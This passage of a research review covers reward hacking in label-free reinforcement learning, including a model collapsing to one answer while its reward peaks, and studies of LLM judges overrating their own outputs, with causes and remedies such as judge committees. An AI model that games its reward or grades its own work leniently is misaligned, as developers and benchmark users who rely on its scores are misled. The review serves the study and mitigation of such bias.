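- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labelled sample, just 1% of DAPO, was enough to choose when to stop.
- **Fixing the labels.** They computed the majority answers once, from the original model, and kept them throughout training. This was more stable than updating the votes and about as accurate.
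- **Using easier problems.** They kept only the third of DAPO on which the original model's samples agreed most. Training stayed stable for three passes and came close to the accuracy of training on the full set with true answers.

Fixed labels remove the reward for giving one answer to everything, because each problem's label no longer depends on the model's current answers. But they cannot correct the original model's mistakes, and they do not guarantee stability. In one deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues drew a single batch of samples, fixed the votes, and made 1,024 updates without drawing new samples. The reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three contests fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues' version kept drawing new samples, which probably explains much of the difference.

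Training on the easier problems may have worked because the model had little to learn from them. The average reward soon settled at around 0.9, so most samples already agreed. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that collapse could still occur with longer training.

Another approach rewards agreement across different wordings of a question. Co-Reward samples answers to the original question and to a paraphrase, and rewards answers that match the majority for each. In their survey, He and colleagues describe it as more robust, although they did not test it themselves. Paraphrasing can expose an answer that depends on the particular wording, but not a model that answers 0 to everything, because that model gives the same answer under any wording.

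### Checks outside the model's probabilities

A more reliable approach is to reward something that the model cannot change by becoming more confident. One example is whether a program passes a test. Another is whether a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks each step of a formal proof, accepts a proof. Lean accepts a valid proof even if the model assigns it a low probability. Even the answer to a hard integral can be checked quickly against numerical values at a few points. He et al. call these external rewards. They require no labeled answers, and the checks stay equally strict as the model improves. Ordinary text can also supply a reward, for example when a model reasons about how a passage continues and its prediction is compared with the original text.

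They tested this idea with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. Solutions take a search to find but only a line of arithmetic to check. They trained two small base models on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's verdict on its own solutions as the reward. Each model wrote a solution and then, in response to a separate prompt, checked whether it used every number exactly once and reached the target.

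This self-verification produced much higher accuracy than rewarding mean log-probability. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to produce wrong solutions that passed its own check. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. An instruction-tuned model started above 60% and ended above 80%. It worked with both checking prompts the researchers tried, while the base model of the same size worked with only one.

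He and colleagues present this as support for external rewards, but the checker was the model they were training, and a short program could have checked the solutions without error. The experiment does establish that a model's verdict can be a better reward than its confidence when checking is much easier than solving. The verdict depended on a calculation about the solution, and writing a more probable solution did not make the arithmetic correct. The verdicts' accuracy settled only somewhere above 50%, so even on simple arithmetic they were far from a substitute for a real check.

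External checks cover only what someone can test, which leaves out the quality of essays and advice. Jin and colleagues point out that thorough test suites are rare even for realistic software, where a program may have to work across a whole codebase.

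## Do models rate their own work too highly?

Developers often use a model to judge work that no program can check, and the judge may be the same model that produced the work. If it overrates its own outputs, its ratings distort the benchmarks that rank models, and training on those ratings can reinforce the error in the model.

Models judge answers in three main ways. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so researchers usually run each comparison twice, swapping the order. In direct scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number. In rubric grading, it checks an answer against a list of yes-or-no items, such as "contains no commas", and the score is the share of items met.

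Self-preference bias is hard to measure in any of these formats because a good model should often prefer its own work. Suppose a model picks its own answer over a rival's 70% of the time. If its answers are better 70% of the time, its verdicts may be fair, but if they are better only half the time, it chose its own 20 percentage points too often. A lenient judge also complicates the measurement because it overrates all answers, including its own. Measuring self-preference therefore requires an independent estimate of quality and a comparison with how the judge rates other models' answers.

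### Human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, took their estimate of quality from people. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and faithfulness to a source text. The same nine models then scored all the answers. In outline, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores from each judge $j$:

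$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j \times \text{own} + \lambda_j \times \text{relative}.$$

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "relative" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it. The term $\alpha_j$ accounts for the judge's general leniency, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self-preference bias is $\gamma_j$, and the bias towards relatives is $\lambda_j$. With $\alpha_j = 0$, $\beta_j = 0.8$ and $\gamma_j = 0.25$, a judge would give 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer that people rated 0.5, and 0.65 to its own answer with the same human rating.

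GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no bias. Llama 3 8B underrated its own, especially on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. These effects were small, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so the differences between models were small too. The bias was about as large as the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

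This method assumes that, apart from any self-preference, judges and people value the same things. If a judge likes a style that people don't care about, and also writes in that style, the method counts the difference as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked one such feature, length, and found that adjusting for it hardly changed the estimates.

### Gold judgments from other models

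Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that people would charge $5,000 to $7,500 to score 2,000 answers that two models scored for $78. Comparing a model's ratings of its own work with scores from strong models that wrote none of the answers is therefore cheaper than comparing them with human ratings.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three such models as "gold" judges. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answers, minus the share in which the gold judges prefer them. In comparisons between answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen preferred its own 52.3% of the time, Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time, and the gold judges preferred Qwen's 54.5% of the time. Qwen's DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, so if anything it underrated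 its own answers, even though it preferred them more often than Llama did.

The gold judges agreed with people on 74 of 100 comparisons between two Llama models. They gave the larger model an overall win rate of 66%, close to the 63% it got from people. The judges are therefore more reliable for averages than for single verdicts.

Small models had much higher DBG scores. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the pattern could also arise if small models were guessing. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time, however bad its answers are. If those answers deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points without any favouritism.

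### Questions with known answers

A program can check answers to mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, so these don't need a gold judge. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

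Strong models were usually right when they preferred their own answers. On MATH500, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

Both findings can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong when its rival is right. Suppose a model is right and its rival wrong on 95 problems, and the reverse is true on 5. If the model votes for its own answer on all 95 and on 4 of the 5, then 96% of its votes for itself are correct, even though it votes for itself on 80% of the problems it got wrong. This also helps explain why larger models can look less biased on the DBG score, which averages over all answers, and more biased on this test, which covers only the mistakes.

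A judge may defend its own mistake without favouring itself, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution to it, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, while keeping the rival answer the same. If the judge votes for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 54% and for the replacements with 34%, only the difference of 20 percentage points counts as self-preference.

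They applied this control to four earlier experiments, including those by both Chen groups, with 37,448 evaluation pairs in all. About 90% of the measured self-preference also appeared with the stand-ins. In 44% of the experiments, there was no excess or the judge rated its own work more harshly.

| Judge and task | Average vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over stand-ins, in points |
|---|---|---|
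| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |

The smallest Qwen model behaved just like a coin flip, which supports the guessing explanation for its high DBG score. But for the large models in the last three rows, about a third of the effect remained. The average of 90% therefore understates the problem for the kind of model people would choose as a judge. Some of these results are based on very few mistakes, such as Qwen2.5-72B's 20 on MATH500.

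A stand-in might be wrong in a more obvious way than the judge's own answer, which would create an excess even without favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Their findings were consistent with the main results but less precise.

### Passing your own failed items

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether models favor their own work when they grade with rubrics. It used 12 models from five families, each as both author and judge. One reason to expect less bias with rubrics is that the judge answers a narrow question for each item and has no rival answer to compare.

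They started from the items that an output truly failed and counted how often the judge passed them anyway. Their measure is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{share of its own failed items that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failed items that it passes}}.$$

Suppose a judge's own outputs failed 50 items and the judge wrongly passed 15 of them, or 30%. If it wrongly passes 20% of the items that unrelated models failed, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A lenient judge that passes 60% of failed items regardless of which model produced the output has a ratio of 1. The denominator excludes other models from the judge's own family because a bias towards them would raise it and hide some of the self-preference.

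Two of the benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench, have items that a program can verify. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. For LiveCodeBench, the judge had to say whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests. The third benchmark, HealthBench, grades medical conversations against more than 48,000 human-written items, many of them subjective. It has no certain answers, so Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority verdict of five large judges, one from each family.

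| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant difference for only two judges. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 comes from passing 7 of the 32 items it had itself failed, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. The evidence is much stronger on LiveCodeBench, where most judges had ratios significantly above 1.

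Pombal and colleagues ran nine of the judges on IFEval using pairwise comparison, rubrics and direct scores. They found that self-preference was clearly worst in pairwise comparison and about the same in the other two formats. They suggest that a judge can more easily identify its own answer when it sees the two side by side.

### What a ratio of 20 means

GPT-5 had the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench but was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The error rates behind the ratios explain how both can be true.

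| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failed tests passed | Unrelated models' failed tests passed | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high mainly because it almost never passed other models' failures. It passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38%), a lower rate than many other judges had on their own failures. If it had passed 19% of unrelated models' failures, its ratio would have been 2. The ratio can be misleading for comparing judges. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio is less than a quarter of gpt-oss-120B's, but the gap between its error rates on its own failures and on unrelated models' failures is larger.

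GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures, but those failures were less than 1% of the roughly 70,000 verdicts in the benchmark, so the errors barely affect its overall accuracy. They would raise its own pass rate by only about two percentage points, because GPT-5 writes good code. The bias is still large among failed tests. Excluding the related model gpt-oss-120B, GPT-5's own code accounted for about 2% of the failed tests but a third of the failures that GPT-5 wrongly passed.

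A ratio near 1 can be equally misleading, because a model can look fair while catching almost no failures. Gemma 3 4B had a ratio of 1.03 on IFEval, but it passed 141 of its own 143 failed items and 96% of other models' failed items.

The difficulty of spotting its mistakes accounts for part of GPT-5's original ratio of 20, but not all of it. A strong model's rare mistakes may be so subtle that any judge would miss them, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. Among the hardest programs with enough data, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14, but gpt-oss-120B's fell to 1.13. When they used only tests that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed, GPT-5's ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model.

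These checks can't rule out that the same misunderstanding affects both the model's answer and its judgement. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it may write the wrong program and then approve it because of the same misreading, while rejecting another model's program that fails the same test in a different way. Someone relying on the verdict is equally misled whether the cause is favouritism or a repeated mistake.

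### How far scores move

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues measured how much self-preference changes a model's total score. They subtracted the reference score from each judge's score for a model, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all 12 models to remove general leniency. After this adjustment, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9.

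Gemma 3 4B's figure probably overstates its self-preference. Six other judges also overrated the model, by 3 to 5 points, and many small judges underrated GPT-5. Weaker judges seem to miss differences in quality, which pushes the scores of both bad and good models towards the middle, whichever of these judges is scoring. Gemma 3 4B also gave its larger relatives 5.8 and 8.5 points too many, so some of the extra points it gave itself reflect favour towards the whole family.

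A shift of 4.6 points would not have changed first place, because GPT-5 led by about eight points on the reference scores. It could easily have changed the order below first place, where four models were within 3.5 points of each other. Self-preference was also stronger on items about communication and emergency referrals than on items without a listed theme, although the estimate for communication is very imprecise.

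### Judges that mark themselves down

On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick judged its own outputs more harshly than those of unrelated models. Among items that failed under the reference verdicts, it passed 17.0% of its own and 24.1% of those from unrelated models, a ratio of 0.71. It was also one of the five judges that supplied the reference verdicts, which could have affected the result, but the ratio was 0.70 when Pombal and colleagues removed it from that group.

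Yang, Hu and colleagues found that self-criticism was about as common as self-preference. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 chat requests, then paired answers whose scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. They counted how often each judge picked its own answer whichever order the two answers were shown in. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

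Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, picking them in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own answers least, picking them in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%.

The baseline does less than Yang, Hu and colleagues intend. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so over many pairs the baseline mostly measures how consistent the judge's choices are. If a judge prefers bullet points and also writes in them, the baseline doesn't remove that preference. Some of the measured bias in both directions may therefore come from style preferences.

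Self-preference also seems to vary by task within the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down on these chat requests, was roughly neutral on IFEval and HealthBench, and was 1.78 times as likely to pass its own failed programs as those of unrelated models. Testing a judge on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its behavior on another.

### Screening résumés

Job applicants use language models to write résumés, and employers use them to screen applicants. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when both sides use the same model. They had several models rewrite only the opening summaries of 2,245 real résumés written before such models were widely used. Each model then chose the stronger summary from pairs describing the same person.

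The bias here is the rate at which a judge selects its own summaries minus the rate at which it selects the alternatives. After adjusting for quality, the bias against human-written summaries ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. Since the judge must choose one of the two, a bias of 82% means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

The adjustment for quality is the weakest part of the study. Xu and colleagues used measures of wording, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, plus a small human check in which 18 people assessed 30 pairs each. The models may have written better summaries in ways the text measures missed.

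In a simulation of hiring in 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written summaries. If 20 in 100 applicants with human-written summaries were shortlisted, about 25 to 32 in 100 applicants who used the employer's model would be. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. In the underlying comparisons, the judging models saw only the summaries and had no job description, so an employer's system that reads the whole résumé against a specific job could behave differently.

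Much of this advantage may come from a general preference for machine-written text. GPT-4o strongly favoured its own summaries over human ones but showed no consistent preference for them over those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of Llama 3.3-70B (a bias of 69%) and GPT-4o (28%). An applicant screened by GPT-4o might therefore have gained about as much from using any of the leading models, but the choice of model also mattered when DeepSeek-V3 was the screener.

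## Why do judges favour their own outputs, and what reduces it?

The contrast between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in the résumé tests suggests that self-preference may have more than one cause. Researchers have proposed four causes, but only familiarity would make judging a hidden form of selection by likelihood.

| Explanation | What sways the judge | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
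| Familiarity | Text that it finds probable | It favours low-perplexity text by any author, and favours its own no further at equal perplexity |
| Self-recognition | Signs that it wrote the text | The bias grows with its ability to recognise its own work |
| Authorship labels | A statement about who wrote the text | A label changes the score of an identical text, even when the label is false |
| Shared errors | Agreement with its own answer | It passes mistakes that it would make itself, including other models' |

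### Do judges reward familiar text?

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested eight models as judges on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the human votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models.

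Wataoka and colleagues then tested the six judges whose token probabilities they could obtain. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with people's choices in each group. Four of the six judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. Every judge also assigned higher probability, on average, to its own answers than to other models' answers. The researchers conclude that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text.

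If so, a judge's score resembles the formula for typicality bias in human raters, which adds a bonus for log-probability to real quality. Best-of-N selection by that score would then partly select for likelihood.

The evidence linking self-preference to low perplexity has two gaps. First, perplexities were unavailable for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began its answer by noting that it cannot see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which looks more like the effect of a policy about how to answer than a response to probable wording. Second, OpenAssistant's Pythia-12B slightly underrated its own answers, even though it assigned them higher probability than others' answers and favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, so favouring such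 text evidently doesn't always produce self-preference.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges comparing answers in different languages, also found that perplexity leaves much of their preference unexplained. A judge's preference correlated with the difference in log-perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. When the perplexity difference was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

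### Training models to recognise their own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one of its own and one by another model or a person. They asked it which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

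The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries also rose. Across the fine-tuned models, the relationship between recognition and preference was roughly linear, even when training used one collection and testing used the other.

The stronger preference does not seem to be a fair response to better summaries after fine-tuning, because judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models. To check whether fine-tuning had changed the judges in some general way, the researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. These copies fell on the same line.

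The line may result partly from the prompt format. Both prompts show the same two summaries and require a "1" or a "2". A model trained to answer with the number of its own summary might keep doing so when asked which summary is better. Both scores would then rise together even if recognition had no influence on judgement. The extra copies do not rule this out, because a model trained to choose the longer summary might also do so under both prompts.

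Llama 2's results are also fragile, because the model reversed its preference in 89% of pairs when the summaries swapped places. On XSUM, the rank correlation between its confidence in recognising a summary and its confidence in preferring it fell from 0.73 to 0.58 after training, while GPT-3.5's rose from 0.41 to 0.74.

Panickssery and colleagues say their results support a causal link but don't prove one. They had no human ratings to show which preferences were deserved, and they suggest testing the link more directly by paraphrasing a summary until the judge no longer recognises it as its own, then checking whether the preference disappears. Roytburg and colleagues' later control fits their account poorly, because GPT-4 judged its own inferior news summaries more harshly than other models' inferior ones.

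### The effect of a label

Panickssery and colleagues also showed the judges labels saying who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of labels from that of writing style by having models select ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with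 10% by chance.

When authorship was hidden, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points lower. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

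Individual judges can be biased even when the average bias is near zero. When the researchers kept all ten judges and allowed the bias to differ between them, the average was again not significant, but the biases had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on which quality was rated. Some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

In a second experiment, judges saw each selection labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "another" label, whether or not the "own" label was true. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only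 lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

The true source made almost no difference, but the design made a difference unlikely because the researchers had deliberately paired selections that the judge had scored about equally without labels.

Labels also affected the scores of 90 research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

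Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity should have produced a bias in the unlabelled ratings, because each judge's own selections matched its usual choices. Their argument is weak evidence against familiarity, since they did not measure perplexity and every selection drew on the same ready-made sentences. The labelled ratings are stronger evidence, because familiarity can't explain why a judge scores the same selection differently when its label changes.

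### Mistakes that the judge would make too

A judge may also pass a wrong answer because it would have given that answer itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of how similar two models' answers are, called CAPA:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over the questions. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on four-choice questions. Unrelated models would agree with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 / 3 = 0.52$. If these two agree with probability 0.76, their CAPA is $(0.76 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52) =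 0.5$. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Nine judge models marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, as measured by CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of the difference in marks is deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

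A judge without the correct answers may mark each answer by comparing it with its own. Suppose two models each get 40 questions wrong, and the judge would share the first model's wrong answer on 20 questions and the second's on 5. The first model would then get 15 more undeserved marks. The correlations don't establish that judges work this way, because models that answer alike may also write alike, and judges may instead favour text that is familiar to them.

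Shared errors also explain a result from Pombal and colleagues better than self-recognition does. On the LiveCodeBench programming tests, gpt-oss-120B passed its own failures about six times as often as it passed those of unrelated models. For GPT-5, a related model, the figure was about nine times. If gpt-oss-120B favoured work because it recognised it as its own, it should not have favoured GPT-5's more. Some of the difference is probably because GPT-5's mistakes are harder for any judge to spot.

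Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a judge from another company may therefore offer less protection as models improve.

### Testing familiarity and recognition on the same outputs

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations with nine open-weight judges. They used the same ratio as in their main results, where 1 means no self-preference.

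To test familiarity, they ranked all the outputs by perplexity under each judge and examined the quarter with the lowest perplexity. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, then split the judge's own outputs into those it identified as its own and those it did not.

| Benchmark | Most probable quarter of outputs | Own outputs, recognised | Own outputs, not recognised |
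|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

If familiarity fully explained why judges favour their own outputs, the ratios in the first column should be close to 1. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was clearly higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61. It was only slightly above 1 on HealthBench and no higher than 1 on IFEval, so the evidence that familiarity isn't the full explanation comes mostly from code. The matching is also rough, because a judge's own programs may still be the most probable ones within that quarter. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be useful.

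Recognition made a large difference on code and a small one on IFEval, where the confidence intervals overlapped. But the cause could run the other way, with a judge identifying a program as its own because it has wrongly judged the program correct.

Output length mattered too. In a test with all 12 judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. This suggests that missed errors are part of the problem, because longer programs are harder to check.

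Likelihood therefore seems to explain only part of the bias in a judge's verdicts. Subtracting the bonus that judges give to low-perplexity text would help with some models and tasks, but it would not remove a judge's bias when it scores its own code.

### Hiding the author

Removing authorship labels prevents the 0.43-point shift that Chae and colleagues measured. This is usually easy, but it is difficult when a model revises its own draft, because the conversation already shows who wrote it.

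A good deal of bias can remain even when the judge is not told which model wrote an output. Pombal and colleagues' prompts did not include this information, yet GPT-5 still strongly favoured its own code.

Rewriting outputs in a uniform style could also remove clues that a judge uses to recognise its own work. Chae and colleagues consider it an open question whether this reliably reduces the bias. Rewriting can't fix shared errors, since a flawed program that looks right to the judge will probably still look right with its variables renamed.

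### Committees of judges

A committee can reduce the effect of a bias that only one judge has, whether it comes from recognition, familiarity or taste. Suppose five judges each pass a faulty output 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote passes it about 6% of the time. If one of the judges wrote the output and always passes its own work, the figure rises to about 18%. If all five judges make the same mistakes, the figure is 20%, the same as for a single judge.

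When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different families, GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench fell from 20.15 to 4.18 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the changes on that benchmark was statistically significant.

The committee still passed GPT-5's failed tests about four times as often as those of unrelated models, partly because GPT-5 voted on its own code. The other judges probably also missed some of GPT-5's subtler mistakes. For Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker coding model, the same ratio was only 0.48.

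The five judges also shared errors. On items that every model had failed, they agreed more often than chance about which failed outputs to mark as passing. Their agreement was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The IFEval figure comes from only 60 items.

Pombal and colleagues' analysis of 2,497 possible committees does not support their claim that accurate judges account for most of the committees' benefit. The analysis predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio for their combined vote, and committees with more accurate members had higher ratios.

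One improvement is to stop judges from voting on their own work, but a judge can still favour other models from its family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels with this rule. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 accepted code that had failed the tests about 12 times as often when it came from gpt-oss-120B, a model in the same family, as when it came from unrelated models. Goel and colleagues' results suggest choosing judges whose errors differ, rather than relying only on whether different companies made them.

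Wataoka and colleagues propose giving a judge less weight on outputs it finds very probable. This would target familiarity directly, but they did not test it, and it requires access to each judge's token probabilities.

### Changing how the judge decides

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests a remedy called activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models supplied reference verdicts. The researchers calculated the average difference between the judge's activations in unbiased and biased verdicts, then added this difference, called a steering vector, to its activations during new comparisons. They also found steering vectors by optimisation and, for comparison, retrained the judge with DPO.

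| Method | Unjustified votes for itself changed | Justified votes for itself changed | Correct votes for the rival changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

These vectors come from comparisons in which authorship was hidden. A good method would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two. The averaged vector changed nearly all of the judge's votes for its own outputs, whether or not they were deserved, so it mostly replaced the judge's bias towards its own work with a bias against it. The optimised vector changed about half of the verdicts that were already correct. DPO was more selective but left about half of the unjustified votes in place. A written warning about self-preference corrected none of the unjustified votes.

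Even the 97% figure is a doubtful measure of success. People who checked the verdicts that the researchers had classed as unjustified agreed with the reference models only 43.8% of the time, and in most cases sided with the judge's original choice.

A less drastic approach is to have judges compare answers on several criteria separately. To keep one familiar feature of style from deciding the whole verdict, Yang, Hu and colleagues made judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. In four judges with strong self-preference, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. It fell most in LongCat-Flash-Chat, by 69.9%, so the average fall in the other three was less than 20%.

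Asking judges to reason more did not reduce the bias. In Yang, Hu and colleagues' tests, having a judge explain its reasoning first sometimes slightly increased it. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5's IFEval ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high effort, well within the margin of error. When they set Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort explicitly, it became more accurate, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

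### Dropping disputed items

Developers can also change the test instead of the judge. Pombal and colleagues found that removing IFEval items on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference. Such items are often ambiguous or hard to check, so a judge's bias can more easily affect the verdict.

This method keeps items on which all the judges make the same mistake, because they agree on them. It also makes the test easier. If the discarded items cover subtle faults in code or medical advice, the remaining scores may be less biased but won't cover the faults that most need checking.

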